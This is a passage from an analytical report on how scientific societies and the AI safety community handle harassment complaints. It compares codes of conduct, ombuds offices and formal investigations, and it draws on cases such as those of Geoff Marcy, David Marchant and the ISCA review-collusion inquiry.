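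ISBA's procedures include an information escrow, but unlike the sealed one that Ayres and Unkovic proposed, it begins with a review by ISBA's committee. If the evidence is too weak for a penalty but worrying enough to keep, the committee stores the file and acts only if more evidence emerges. A complainant can ask for the escrow, though the committee decides whether to use it. The early review records memories while they are fresh, but senior people in the field, and perhaps the accused, learn of the complaint before it is stored. Someone in Ana's position would therefore still risk retaliation.

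The machine learning conference NIPS introduced a new code of conduct in 2018 and changed its acronym to NeurIPS, according to its *Diversity & Inclusion*. The copy of that code in Currier (2018) directed complaints to the diversity and inclusion co-chairs, who handled them with the general chair and the conference's board, so researchers were judging their colleagues. NeurIPS has since given the interviews and fact-finding to its human resources counselors, and its Ethics and Grievance Committee reviews the code every year.

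NeurIPS has also enforced the code in public. In *Our Commitment to Respect, Inclusivity, and Upholding Our Values* (2024), its board and organisers said that an invited speaker's remarks about Chinese scholars had directly violated the code. In *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* (2025), issued during an investigation of an incident with OpenReview, the website that manages its peer review, the conference threatened "maximum penalties" for harassment or retaliation.

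### Two policies around AI safety

EA UK is a charity for people in the effective altruism movement in Britain, and PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI's *Sexual Harassment Policy* shares much of its wording with EA UK's policy of the same name but adds a good deal of procedure.

| Element | EA UK | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any time or place | Any time or place |
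| Prohibited conduct | Unwelcome sexual advances, with examples | Unwelcome sexual conduct, with examples |
| Reporting route | A staff member, a volunteer, or a social worker at the Centre for Effective Altruism | A safeguarding contact or deputy; an outside contact "to be confirmed" |
| Who decides | EA UK | The safeguarding contact, with senior leaders where appropriate |
| Sanctions | Temporary or permanent exclusion | A range from an informal reminder to a permanent ban |
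| Ban on retaliation | None | Yes |
| Appeal | None | The complainant can go to the outside contact |
| Publication of outcomes | None | None |

Both policies include a way to report misconduct, which about a quarter of the biology codes lacked, and both organisations promise to follow up within three working days. Both policies also apply beyond official events, which suits a community whose members share houses. However, neither organisation can remove someone from a job or a home, so exclusion would mainly hurt people who depend on the organisation's events.

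Both definitions are narrower than the National Academies' and do not cover sexist hostility. A woman in EA UK whose colleagues constantly belittle women's abilities would have no clear claim under the group's harassment policy. PauseAI has a separate code of conduct for other violations.

EA UK says its aim is "not to judge the situation", but it may ask an accused person to leave permanently. Someone could therefore lose their community without a finding that they did anything wrong, and with no appeal. The policy does provide for a representative to speak to the accused and any witnesses after a formal complaint. PauseAI distinguishes more clearly between suspension and formal action. It can suspend a person while it looks into a complaint, without treating the suspension as a judgement of fault, and it must put the allegations to them before it takes formal action. Like EA UK, it gives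 the accused no appeal.

PauseAI's policy requires an independent person to handle complaints about the safeguarding contact or senior leaders, and to hear appeals. The most serious gap in the policy is that PauseAI has not yet named this person. Until it does, anyone with a complaint about a leader has to take it to that leader's colleagues. EA UK's third contact works for another organisation, but both organisations belong to the same movement and their staff may well know each other.

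### Whether codes change behaviour

Almost nobody has measured whether written policies reduce harassment. Counting complaints isn't enough to find out, because a good code should prevent some incidents and also persuade more people to report the rest. Suppose that 100 incidents occur at a society's events each year and people report 5% of them, which makes five complaints. If a new code cuts the incidents to 70 and doubles the reporting rate to 10%, the society receives seven complaints, a 40% increase even though harassment has fallen by 30%.

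The American Physical Society's *2025 Ethics Report* shows complaints rising from 17 to 33 in a year, which the society took as a sign that more people were speaking up. More misconduct or better record-keeping could also explain the increase, and the society's *2024 Ethics Report* gave better record-keeping as a possible reason for an earlier one. Regular anonymous surveys of members could tell these explanations apart.

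The best argument for codes is an indirect one, that setting out consequences may improve the organisational climate. But if nobody enforces a code, people may learn that complaining is useless.

Critics object that codes are vague, and some clauses are. NeurIPS bans "unwelcome attention" and "boisterous" conduct, and ISBA forbids members to act against the interests of the society or the profession. NeurIPS also prohibits false claims about its own business, which organisers could use against someone who publicly accuses them of mishandling a complaint. NeurIPS replies, correctly, that no list of misconduct could be complete, and harassers do adapt to narrow rules. Giving examples and allowing appeals limits the harm from vague rules better than trying to list every offence.

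Vague rules also make selective enforcement easier, and secrecy makes it hard to detect. NeurIPS could act quickly against its 2024 speaker because an audience had heard the remarks. A student's complaint about a private conversation is much harder to prove, and if the organisers dismissed it because the accused was a famous researcher, outsiders would be unlikely to find out. Figures on complaints and penalties, like those AGU published until 2021, let outsiders check enforcement at least roughly.

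The criticism that codes are only for show fits some organisations better than others. It takes organisers very little effort to add a tick-box at registration, or to publish a policy whose outside contact does not yet exist. AGU has imposed sanctions, which is evidence that its code is not only for show. In AI safety, even publishing figures can reveal who was involved, a risk that a large society avoids. If a group of 50 people reports one complaint and one exclusion, everyone in it will know who left. To reduce this risk, several groups could publish joint figures, or each could publish totals covering several years.

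## Ombuds offices and confidential contacts

A code of conduct tells Ana where to send a complaint, but she may want advice before deciding whether to make one. Some research institutions employ people to give it. An ombuds office advises people with a complaint and explains the complaints procedure, but does not judge the complaint or take part in the procedure. A confidential adviser does a similar job but openly supports the person seeking advice. Radboud University (2026), in the Netherlands, reports that its advisers may accompany someone to a conversation with a third party or support them through a complaints procedure, and that the person always keeps control.

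### The four standards

The International Ombuds Association's *Comparison Table for IOA Standards of Practice* (2022) names four principles behind the profession's standards: independence, impartiality, informality and confidentiality. Under these standards, to be independent, an ombuds must work apart from the organisation's other departments and report to its most senior leaders. An ombuds must hold no other position that could reasonably seem to compromise the role, so a personnel director or a member of a disciplinary committee could not also serve as ombuds.

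An ombuds is impartial, so they cannot act as Ana's advocate or defend the organisation against her. The role is also informal, so the ombuds does not investigate, make findings or punish anyone, and talking to the ombuds does not count as making a complaint to the organisation. The ombuds must keep confidential who came and what they said, unless they have permission to share it or someone is in serious and imminent danger. How far a court would respect that confidentiality depends on local law. The International Ombuds Association (2026) reports that the American Bar Association urged US states in February 2026 to adopt a model act on ombuds practice. The act has no force in a state until that state passes it.

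Visitors can speak freely largely because the ombuds has so little power. Someone who wants a harasser removed has to go elsewhere.

### One visit

AI safety could have an ombuds office like the one serving the American Economic Association (AEA), a professional society for economists. An outside firm, MWI, runs that office, and MWI's *AEA Ombuds Team Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains what a visitor can expect.

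Ana would choose one of three ombuds to contact, anonymously if she preferred. She would probably get a reply within a business day. In the meeting, she would describe what the mentor had done, and the ombuds would ask what she wanted to happen. She would not need to bring evidence.

The ombuds would then go through her options, including doing nothing. They could explain how to file a formal complaint, help her prepare for a difficult conversation with her director, or lead a discussion between the people involved. If she agreed, they could raise the matter with the leadership. CERN's *The Ombud* (2022), a talk by the ombud of the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, adds shuttle mediation, in which the ombud goes back and forth between two people in a dispute. Mediation suits a quarrel between equals better than Ana's case, because she would be negotiating with her landlord and her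 best source of references.

MWI's ombuds cannot give Ana legal advice or counselling, decide who is right, accept a formal complaint or testify for her later. Ana cannot waive the ombuds' confidentiality, because MWI treats the privilege as belonging to the ombuds team. If her director later claimed she had invented the harassment after a bad review, she could not call the ombuds as a witness to confirm that she had described it months earlier. She might also leave the meeting thinking she had reported the mentor, when her organisation had not been told.

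The exceptions to confidentiality are less clear than they should be. In one answer, MWI mentions only an imminent risk of serious physical harm, but in another it adds "suspicion of abuse of any kind", which the ombuds must disclose and which could be read to include much harassment. Ana would do well to ask about this before telling her story.

The association's leaders periodically receive anonymised data on trends, along with nonbinding recommendations. The ombuds keep no information that identifies visitors, so if five fellows visited the office about the same mentor over five years, it would have no file linking their visits.

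### What offices hear

CERN introduced its ombud alongside a code of conduct in 2010. The ombud serves students, visiting scientists and contractors' employees as well as staff, and must send the Director-General an annual report with anonymous statistics. According to CERN, the office had 151 visitors in 2022. Only 11% of them, about 17 people, authorised the ombud to take action such as contacting a supervisor (CERN, 2023). In a survey that year, 78% of respondents thought talking to the ombud had helped with their problem, and 95% would recommend a visit to a colleague, though satisfied visitors may have been more likely to answer.

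Many visitors therefore seem to have wanted only a conversation. In the other 89% of cases the ombud could not approach anyone, however serious the visitor's account. Most of these cases were probably not about misconduct. Conflicts with superiors made up 34% of the issues in 2021, and CERN's *The Ombud provides independent, impartial, informal and confidential support* (2025) describes most recent issues as conflicts between people with different ideas or ways of working, so an ombuds office's case numbers are a poor measure of harassment.

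CERN handles discipline separately. CERN's *2024 Annual Report* on disputes and discipline lists two warnings, two reprimands and one dismissal. None of the five entries mentions harassment, although one reprimand went to someone who had coerced a student into misusing an allowance. In the same year, an international labour tribunal found flaws in CERN's investigation of harassment complaints that a staff member had filed in 2021 and 2022, and awarded damages. The tribunal did not order a new investigation, so its ruling covers CERN's procedure and not the alleged harassment.

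The ombuds office at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, has reported less often. Its *Annual Report 2013-2017* presents five years of case data, followed by observations on systemic problems. Reporting so rarely can delay news of a problem.

### Complaints that investigators cannot pursue

Researchers at the Max Planck Society, which runs research institutes across Germany, can report misconduct to an internal investigations unit or to outside "Lawyers of Trust", and either channel can lead to an investigation. The society began using an external law firm after complaints of bullying at its astrophysics institute in Garching, near Munich. Physics World reports that 84% of the 61 researchers who answered a survey at the institute were satisfied with their supervisors, while three reported bullying and two reported sexual harassment. Martin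 Stratmann, then the society's president, conceded that the earlier complaint structure was "not optimal".

In March 2025 the broadcaster DW and the magazine *Der Spiegel* published an investigation of the society. Their reporters reviewed complaints that researchers had submitted through the society's own channels and interviewed more than 30 scientists, most of them from abroad. Over half of the scientists interviewed described experiencing or witnessing misconduct by senior staff, often institute directors. These accounts were allegations, and the interviewees were not a random sample, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common misconduct was.

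The Max Planck Society sued over *Der Spiegel*'s account of those channels. The society's *Court dismisses SPIEGEL's appeal* (2026) describes a December 2025 ruling by a Munich appeal court that the magazine had made false factual claims about two cases. In one, the complainant had not consented to a formal investigation. In the other, a postdoctoral researcher had not told the law firm about the specific incidents in the article or named his institute. The society was therefore unable to investigate either case fully. *Der Spiegel* corrected its reporting and accepted the ruling in January 2026. The ruling did not settle whether anyone had bullied those researchers, and this summary of it comes from the society, which won the case.

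The two cases show that a confidential channel can produce no result even when its operators follow their rules. A researcher who withholds a name, an institute or consent is safer from retaliation but leaves investigators with little to examine. It might have helped to explain more clearly at the start what investigators need and what happens without it. Max Planck PostdocNet (2025), which represents the society's postdoctoral researchers, called the existing channels an important basis for fighting abuse of power and encouraged people to use them, but also wanted senior leaders to be held accountable.

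### Separating advice from discipline in economics

The American Economic Association (AEA) began by giving one person several roles. Its *Letter to AEA Membership Regarding the New AEA Ombudsperson* (2019) introduced Leto Copeley, an employment lawyer who would advise members and, with their permission, keep permanent records to help identify repeat offenders. She could also investigate allegations about AEA events or officers and report her findings to the executive committee. For other allegations, she needed the complainant's permission.

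In March 2020 the American Economic Association assigned formal complaints to an Ethics Committee made up of its president and two other board members. That year the committee reviewed "a number of" complaints and worked on one investigation, according to its *Report of the Ethics Committee* (2021). The work took many hours and significant money, including fees for an outside investigator and lawyers. The committee had no power to compel witnesses.

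The American Economic Association (AEA) finished separating its ombuds role from investigation in November 2023. Its *Message from the President* (2023) announced that MWI's team would replace Copeley and would not do any investigating or fact-finding, in line with the ombuds profession's standards. MWI also runs a separate Reporting Lockbox, a version of the information escrow. If two members log reports about the same person, MWI contacts each of them separately and asks whether they are willing to communicate with each other. Each can agree, leave the report active or withdraw it.

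Ayres and Unkovic's escrow would forward matching complaints to the institution. The Lockbox instead puts the reporters in touch and leaves the decision to them, and the AEA cannot see the entries. Someone in Ana's position could therefore find out that she was not alone before she risked anything. But two frightened people may talk and still decide not to complain, and the institution would then never learn of the matching reports.

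The American Economic Association's *Procedures Upon Receipt of Complaints Regarding Conduct of AEA Members* (2020) requires a member to file a written complaint and the committee to get the board's approval before investigating. As far as reasonably possible, both sides receive notice of the complaint, can submit statements and name witnesses, and may bring a supporter, who can be a lawyer. Neither may cross-examine the other. After the committee reports, both can object in writing before the board votes. Sanctions range from a private reprimand to loss of membership and require a two-thirds majority. The board's decision cannot be appealed. Either side may face sanctions for circulating the committee's report without permission, which makes it hard for a complainant to show that the committee did poor work.

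The American Economic Association (AEA) usually keeps cases secret unless it decides to make a sanction public. On 2 December 2025 it announced a lifetime ban on Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary and president of Harvard, and accepted his resignation from membership. The ban also covers the association's events and refereeing or editing for its journals. The AEA condemned his conduct, "as reflected in publicly reported communications", as inconsistent with its standards and with the trust placed in mentors (American Economic Association, 2025).

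Those communications were messages between Summers and the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which a congressional committee had released. In some, Summers asked for advice about pursuing a younger economist whom he described as a mentee, according to The Harvard Crimson's *American Economic Association Imposes Lifetime Membership Ban on Summers Over Epstein Revelations* (2025). Summers called his continued contact with Epstein "misguided" and said he was ashamed. The AEA did not announce a finding that he had harassed anyone. He had already left or lost positions at several organisations, including OpenAI.

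The ban shows that the AEA will punish a very prominent member. It is much weaker evidence that the system works for junior economists, because the AEA relied on messages that anyone could read. The committee would find it much harder to judge a complaint supported only by a student's own account.

Outsiders also cannot check how the board reached its decision. Even a large profession has trouble finding judges who do not know the accused, and The American Prospect (2025) points out that the association's president was a colleague and co-author of Summers. The AEA's rules require a committee member with such a connection to withdraw and be replaced, but the association has published nothing about who took part.

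### The Community Health team

The Community Health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism receives concerns about people in the effective altruism movement, some of whom work in AI safety. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2022) wrote that, in its work on interpersonal harm, the team tries to reduce the risk of harm to community members while being fair to people. The team spends most of its time on other work, and some of the practices described there have since changed.

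The team later became Community Health and Special Projects, a name meant to cover its work beyond mental health and interpersonal harm. People can report concerns through an anonymous form or ask for an anonymous live chat (Centre for Effective Altruism, *Community Health & Special Projects*). In September 2024 the team had three community liaisons (Wise, Low and Darnell, 2024, *Contact people for the EA community*). The team encourages people to pass on even small pieces of information, because several together may reveal a pattern.

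The Centre for Effective Altruism's *What does "community health" mean?* describes the community health team's tasks, which include listening to people who have had bad experiences, talking to people who have caused harm about how to behave better, and advising organisations. The team is not an ombuds office and has powers that such an office lacks.

| Standard | AEA ombuds team | Community Health team |
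|---|---|---|
| Independence | Works for an outside firm | Works for the centre that runs the events |
| Impartiality | Takes no side and judges nobody | Forms a view on whether someone is a risk |
| Informality | Cannot investigate or penalise | Can restrict people from the centre's events |
| Confidentiality | Needs permission to share, except in cases of danger or abuse | Can inform other groups and organisations about a problem |

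Someone can still report to the team anonymously or ask for discretion. But the few people who receive that request also have a duty to protect everyone else at the next conference, so they have a reason to press for permission to act, or to act without revealing the full story.

### Whether a small field can keep the roles apart

Defenders of the combined team can point to a drawback of separation. CERN's ombud could act for only 11% of visitors, and MWI's office has no file linking one visitor to the next. A central team that keeps reports can notice when a man quietly excluded by a student group in one city applies to a conference in another. It can also act within days, whereas a committee may need months.

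Conference organisers can also reasonably refuse to admit someone on evidence that would not justify an employer firing them. But this argument is weaker in AI safety, where a mentor excluded from the main conferences could also lose collaborators and job offers.

If the person reporting misconduct does not want the accused to know, a team that respects her wish must either do nothing or act against someone who cannot respond. Critics argue that the team should be extremely cautious about restricting anyone after hearing only one side. AEA members under investigation normally have the right to know the complaint and respond before the board votes. A reasonable compromise would be to allow short, narrow restrictions without notice, such as exclusion from one event, but require notice and a chance to reply before a long exclusion or a warning to employers.

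Combining the roles may also keep people like Ana from asking for advice. Suppose advice alone is worth 1 to her, on the same invented scale that put the harm from retaliation at 15. If there is a chance *q* that the team's action lets the mentor identify her and retaliate, asking is worthwhile only if 15*q* is less than 1, which means *q* must be below about 7%. If the harm is 40, *q* must be below 2.5%. An ombuds who needs her permission to act brings *q* close to zero. This calculation leaves out whatever Ana would gain if the team did act, and some people write to the team because they want the other person kept away.

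There is little direct evidence that combining the roles reduces reporting. The CERN figures suggest that many people value a conversation that leads to no further action, but most of them had sought help with ordinary conflicts. The AEA separated its roles after several years with a combined ombudsperson, citing professional standards. Its example shows that separation is practical, but doesn't show that it increased reporting.

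A small field can probably afford a separate body for confidential advice. The International Ombuds Association runs an ombuds programme for its own members, which saw 16 visitors in 35 meetings in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. Those visitors were under 1.5% of the membership, which implies somewhat more than a thousand members, about as many people as worked full-time on AI safety in 2025. AI safety would probably pay more for such a programme, because an association of ombuds has unusually easy access to ombuds. But even at a hypothetical price of $500,000 a year, an outside office would cost less than 0.1% of the $566 million that Manifund's listed funders gave in 2025.

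Investigations are much harder to afford. The AEA's committee spent heavily in a year when it investigated one complaint, and a nonprofit with nine staff could not do the same. AI safety organisations could plausibly pay an outside firm for advice, share a list of paid investigators, and leave decisions about conference admission with a team like Community Health. Ana could then talk to someone who had no say over her future or the mentor's.

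Someone would still have to pay for the outside office. If Coefficient Giving paid, a researcher with a complaint about one of its grantmakers might doubt the office's independence, even if its contract guaranteed it. A group of funders could instead pay for several years in advance, under a contract that no single funder could end.

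## Investigations and sanctions in astronomy, Antarctic research and computing

If Ana speaks to an ombuds and then files a formal complaint, someone must establish what happened and decide what to do about the mentor. Universities and scientific societies go through much the same stages, and friendship, rivalry or shared money can bias each stage.

### The stages of an investigation

At intake, an organisation decides whether a complaint falls under its rules and contains enough to investigate. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society with more than 100,000 members, considers complaints about its publications only from people who identify themselves and attach evidence. It withholds the complainant's name from the accused, but in a small field the accused can often guess who complained. The California Court of Appeal described one example in *O'Brien v. The Regents of the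 University of California* (2023). In 2014 a doctoral student leaving Berkeley complained about James O'Brien, a computer graphics professor, in an anonymous exit survey. The department chair raised the comments with O'Brien informally, and he quickly identified her as the likely source. Berkeley opened a formal investigation only after another woman complained in 2017. The investigation led to a finding against O'Brien, which he challenged unsuccessfully in court.

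The organisation then chooses an investigator. Colleagues understand the work but may share grants with the accused, and a university's own investigators work for an employer that could lose a prominent researcher. Outside investigators have fewer ties but cost more. ACM spent over $125,000 on legal and investigative fees in the second half of 2022, according to Communications of the ACM's *Disclosure Committee Report* (2023).

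Investigators next collect records and interview witnesses. There may be no other witnesses to the harassment itself, so they look for people the complainant told at the time. In O'Brien's case, the panel gave weight to what the complainant had told her partner, her former adviser and a co-author immediately afterwards. Ana's confidants may include the mentor's housemates, who have reasons not to get involved.

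The decision-makers then apply a standard of proof. Workplace inquiries usually use the preponderance of the evidence, which means that an allegation is more likely than not to be true. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard. The law gives it no exact number, but if we set it at 75% for illustration, a panel that thinks an allegation 65% likely to be true would uphold it under the lower standard and reject it under the higher one. The two standards can apply to the same case at different stages. Michigan State University's *Faculty Handbook*, for instance, requires clear and convincing evidence for faculty discipline unless another rule sets a different standard. A panel of the accused's friends may also demand more certainty than the rules do, and outsiders would have no way to know.

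At many universities, one body investigates and another decides on the sanction. At the University of California, a faculty committee hears the evidence and sends its recommendation to the campus chancellor. Professors on the committee may sympathise with a colleague, and administrators may worry about publicity. University of California (2025) proposed rules that would let faculty from other campuses hear a case if the accused's own campus can't appoint a panel within 14 days.

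An appeal can cover the finding, the sanction or both. ACM allows 30 days to appeal and requires new material or a substantive reason to decide differently. In a small organisation, every senior person may have taken part in the first decision, leaving none to review it independently.

Finally, the organisation decides whom to tell. ACM's disclosure committee observed that word can spread even when ACM informs only a few people in confidence, and that suspicion of an investigation had harmed some people's careers. If the organisation stays silent, people in a close community may hear a rumour without any official finding to correct it.

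### Geoff Marcy at Berkeley

In 2015 the University of California, Berkeley found that Geoff Marcy, a leading discoverer of planets outside the solar system, had violated its sexual harassment policies between 2001 and 2010. Ghorayshi (2015), in *Famous Berkeley Astronomer Violated Sexual Harassment Policies Over Many Years*, traced students' complaints back to December 2004, when Ruth Murray-Clay, who represented the graduate students, raised them with Marcy. More women came to her over the next year, and she went to the department chair. By her account, he defended Marcy and said he couldn't respond to anonymous accusations. She and three other women later tried to file a complaint with the university, but it would not accept complaints made on someone else's behalf.

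The next chair, Gibor Basri, heard similar accounts in 2006. He went to the university's harassment office, which told him that the women had to come forward themselves, and he then reprimanded Marcy in private. Basri, a close friend of Marcy's since the 1990s, said that he could do no more, and the rules partly support him. But a friend who leads the department is badly placed to judge whether a private reprimand has worked. Murray-Clay said that others kept quiet because astronomers did not want to make an enemy of someone who controlled data they might need.

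The women finally complained because people outside the department brought them together and astronomers elsewhere encouraged several of them to file. One complainant had believed for years that she was the only one. A tenured Berkeley professor submitted the first two complaints in the summer of 2014. The investigator applied the preponderance of the evidence standard and, according to Physics Today's *UC Berkeley releases report on Geoffrey Marcy sexual harassment investigation* (2015), finished the report in June 2015.

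Berkeley did not dismiss Marcy. Its leaders said they had no authority to discipline him on their own. A faculty hearing would have required stronger evidence than the investigation had, and a three-year time limit applied. Instead, they had Marcy accept strict rules on his contact with students and give up his usual right to a hearing if he broke them. This protected students sooner than a hearing that he might have won. But the university told only seven people the outcome, and the complainants did not learn the rules, so the students best placed to notice a breach didn't know that any rules existed.

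The earlier inaction may also have let the time limit for discipline expire. The rule in force in 2012 barred discipline once three years had passed since the chancellor "knew or should have known" of a violation, and a report to a department chair counted as notice to the chancellor. Conversations with the chairs in 2005 and 2006 could therefore have started the three-year period, which would have ended before anyone investigated. It is uncertain how a hearing would have ruled, because in O'Brien's case the university's committee decided that a vague early complaint had not started the period.

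BuzzFeed News published the outcome on 9 October 2015. Marcy had posted an apology two days earlier in which he accepted that some women had not welcomed his behaviour but disputed some of the complaints. More than 2,500 academics signed a petition supporting the women, dozens of colleagues called for him to leave, and he resigned on 14 October. Berkeley released its report in December, after several publications requested it under public records law.

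The University of California then changed its rules. Its president told campuses to inform the chancellor of every harassment investigation of a faculty member and to keep records of discipline and early settlements indefinitely (Napolitano, 2016). Unions representing postdoctoral researchers and graduate students still objected that the faculty senate had too much influence over cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC president calls for stronger steps in faculty sexual harassment cases* (2016). In 2017 the university clarified that the three-year period starts when a department chair, a more senior administrator or the harassment office receives a report, and that complainants face no deadline. A later state audit found inconsistent discipline and time frames across the campuses, the Santa Barbara Independent reported.

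### David Marchant and the US Antarctic Program

David Marchant, a geologist at Boston University, led research trips to Antarctica. A student in a remote camp depends on the expedition leader for far more than a reference and cannot easily leave. In 2016 Jane Willenbring complained to the university about his conduct on an expedition in 1999–2000, when she was his graduate student. She had since held a faculty post at the University of Pennsylvania, according to a 2017 article in The Daily Pennsylvanian, and her career no longer depended on him.

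The university's equal opportunity office investigated for 13 months. It drew on accounts from more than 30 witnesses and over 1,000 pages of records, according to Fox News' *University professor sexually harassed grad student on trip*. In November 2017 the office found by a preponderance of the evidence that Marchant had sexually harassed Willenbring. The investigators found no credible evidence for her allegations of physical attacks and other abuse. Marchant denied the allegations during the investigation.

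The university's senior officials and its faculty then disagreed about the sanction. The dean recommended dismissal, and Marchant appealed to the provost, Jean Morrison, who had announced the finding. She rejected the appeal in early 2018. Marchant then exercised his right to a hearing before five faculty members, who recommended three years' suspension without pay followed by a return in good standing. The university's president, Brown (2019), wrote to the faculty that he had reviewed the evidence and decided on dismissal. The trustees upheld his decision on 12 April 2019, two and a half years after the complaint.

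Both sides accepted that Marchant had harassed a student. His peers may have been lenient towards a colleague, or administrators may have been harsher because the case was in the news. Brown's letter did not give the panel's reasons or his own, so outsiders can't tell whether either is true. The process at least guaranteed that people other than administrators examined the case before Marchant lost his job.

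In 2021, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency, commissioned a study of the wider US Antarctic Program, which it runs. The researchers conducted more than 80 interviews and surveyed 880 current and recent employees, NPR (2022) reported. Of the women surveyed, 72% called sexual harassment a problem, and 59% said they had experienced harassment or assault in Antarctica. Many people in the programme felt "deeply betrayed" by what they saw as a failure to hold offenders accountable, according to the American Institute of Physics.

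In 2024 the NSF surveyed the programme again, inviting all 2,760 people who had deployed in the 2022 to 2024 seasons (NSF, *Fact Sheet on USAP SAHCS Data*, 2025). More than 40% of those who answered had experienced sexual assault or harassment. This was not necessarily an improvement on the earlier 59%, which covered only women, while the later figure covered everyone who answered. People with bad experiences may also have been more likely to answer. If half of those invited had answered, and none of the others had experienced assault or harassment, the rate among all those invited would be about 20%.

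Since the 2022 report, the NSF has had a dedicated office for preventing and responding to assault and harassment. The agency plans to repeat the survey, using the 2024 results as a baseline. These measures are separate from the conditions it attaches to research grants.

### The ISCA inquiries in computer architecture

Huixiang Chen, a doctoral student at the University of Florida, died by suicide in June 2019. He left notes accusing his supervisor, Tao Li, of coercing him to submit a paper with faulty results to that year's International Symposium on Computer Architecture (ISCA), a leading computer design conference. Members of the field asked the conference's sponsors, ACM and the engineering society IEEE, to investigate, and alleged that people had leaked confidential reviews and influenced the paper's acceptance.

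The computer architecture groups of ACM and IEEE appointed a four-member committee. Two members belonged to the conference's programme committee, which selects papers, and the other two were senior people in the field. In *Information about the ISCA’19 investigation*, Falsafi and Torrellas, who chaired the groups, rejected the charge that the field was investigating itself. They stressed that no committee member had reviewed the paper and that representatives of ACM and IEEE had taken part. In December 2019 the committee reported no evidence of misconduct in the review process.

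A month later an anonymous blogger posted confidential details of the submission and its reviews, which showed that someone had breached the process. The first committee had interviewed programme committee members but missed a witness. Nobody has shown that the investigators protected a friend, but the inquiry depended heavily on people in the field volunteering information about their colleagues, and some would have had to admit their own part.

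ACM set up a second inquiry, described in its *Public Announcement of the Results of the Joint Investigative Committee (JIC) Investigation* (2021). ACM screened the committee's members for conflicts of interest and hired a law firm and forensic investigators. They contacted about 75 people from the programme committee, interviewed roughly 20 members of the community in depth, translated hundreds of messages and examined several devices. The work took over 800 hours. The committee also opened anonymous tip lines, although ACM does not normally accept anonymous claims in publication complaints.

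In October 2020 ACM's publications board found, by clear and convincing evidence, that several people had shared reviewers' names and scores and colluded in support of a submission. It also found that an author had coerced a co-author who had repeatedly doubted the results into submitting the work. The penalties ranged from warning letters to a 15-year ban. Some people appealed to ACM's president, who upheld the decisions.

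ACM named nobody when it announced the results in February 2021. The elected officers of SIGARCH, its architecture group, asked how doctoral applicants could find out whether a future supervisor was under sanction. That June, ACM's council expelled Li and made an exception to its usual secrecy. *Upholding ACM's Principles*, published in Communications of the ACM, gave his name, the findings that he had coerced Chen and undermined peer review at several conferences, and the length of his publishing ban, which lasts until 2036.

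ASPLOS, a related conference that Li had also undermined, had already stopped reviewers from choosing which papers to review, partly because of concern about collusion. SIGARCH and TCCA's *Best Practices for Conference Reviewing* (2021) recommended the same rule across the field. ACM also built a database of sanctions, which organisers now search before appointing volunteers. According to SIGCHI, ACM's group for human-computer interaction, a chair who finds an active ban does not learn what the person did or how long the ban lasts.

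In the database's first year or so, organisers searched it almost 400,000 times and found no one seeking a role from which ACM had barred them. The disclosure committee took this as good evidence that people comply with their bans. The searches don't show whether banned people behave better elsewhere, and a student choosing a supervisor cannot search the database.

### What the three cases have in common

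| | Astronomy | Antarctic geology | Computer architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known complaint to finding | 10½ years (2004 to 2015) | 13 months (2016 to 2017) | 16 months (2019 to 2020) |
| Investigator | Berkeley's harassment office | Boston University's equal opportunity office | A committee from the field, then a screened committee with outside investigators |
| What prompted action | Several women complained together | A former student complained | An anonymous blogger posted confidential documents |
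| Sanction | A conduct agreement; Marcy resigned after press reports | Dismissal | Penalties for several people; expulsion and a ban until 2036 for Li |
| What the institution published | The report, after a leak and records requests | Letters on the finding and the dismissal | A summary without names, then a statement naming Li |
| Those who complained | One had already left astronomy; another, a witness, left academia | Had gone on to a faculty career | Chen had died; the blogger remained anonymous |

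In all three cases, the evidence that led to a finding came mainly from people the accused could no longer easily harm or could not identify. One woman complained about Marcy eight years after the incident, when she had already left astronomy. Willenbring waited more than 15 years. Chen had told friends about his supervisor, but the societies acted only after his death. Publicity led to Marcy's resignation and reopened the ISCA inquiry, and both institutions changed their rules under public pressure.

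These three cases can't show how often investigations fail, because each became known partly through its failures or its prominence. Suppose an office mishandles five of 100 complaints, and reporters cover four of those five but only one of the other 95. Then 80% of the published cases are failures, although the true rate is 5%. The University of California Academic Senate's *UCPT Annual Report 2016-17* lists 113 instances of sexual violence or harassment over three years, about a quarter of them by faculty, and few of these became national news. Published cases also leave out everyone who never complained.

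### People whom investigators clear

People cleared by an inquiry are even less visible. ACM found no violation in 68 (37%) of the 183 publication complaints from 2017 to 2025 that it had resolved, according to its *Ethics and Plagiarism Update*. Most complaints concern plagiarism and similar matters, and an unsupported complaint may still be true. ACM does not name the people it clears. Under its 2023 draft policy, it could have stated that someone had committed no violation only if the complaint had become public, and only after consulting that person.

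Li was partly cleared. WUFT's *University of Florida Professor Resigns Amid Investigations Into Student's Suicide* (2021) reports that one university inquiry into his treatment of students concluded that he had not engaged in abusive conduct, while another found that he had destroyed documents and improperly used outside communication channels. ACM later found that he had coerced Chen. The university and ACM applied different rules to different questions, and ACM had the results of a forensic investigation. A fair account should include both the clearance and the findings against him, just as an account of Marchant's case should include the allegations that investigators did not uphold.

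Due process means that the accused knows the allegation, can answer it and gets a decision from someone impartial. O'Brien argued that Berkeley had acted too late and had no power over an incident at a conference in Singapore. A faculty committee heard evidence over four days, and the university imposed a censure and a one-year suspension, although an administrator had intended to propose three years. The courts found the process fair. Berkeley could defend its decision because it had held a hearing and recorded its reasons. A nonprofit that excludes someone after a few private conversations would have much less evidence of a fair process to show a court.

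Organisations also keep quiet because they fear being sued for defamation. ACM's disclosure committee proposed telling community leaders about people found to have committed serious violations. ACM's lawyers said this carried a significant risk of a defamation claim, even if ACM withheld the name, because people familiar with the case might recognise the person. They added that ACM had no duty to name known harassers. Publishing only formal findings and describing them exactly should reduce the risk because truth is generally a defence, but an accurate statement can still lead to an expensive lawsuit.

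An organisation can punish an innocent person or leave a guilty one unpunished, and the right standard of proof depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the allegation is true, *F* the cost of punishing an innocent person and *M* the cost of failing to act on real misconduct. Acting does less expected harm than not acting if

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, the preponderance standard. If punishing an innocent person is three times as harmful as the other mistake, the threshold is 75%. If a step harms the accused only a quarter as much as inaction would harm others, it is justified at 20%.

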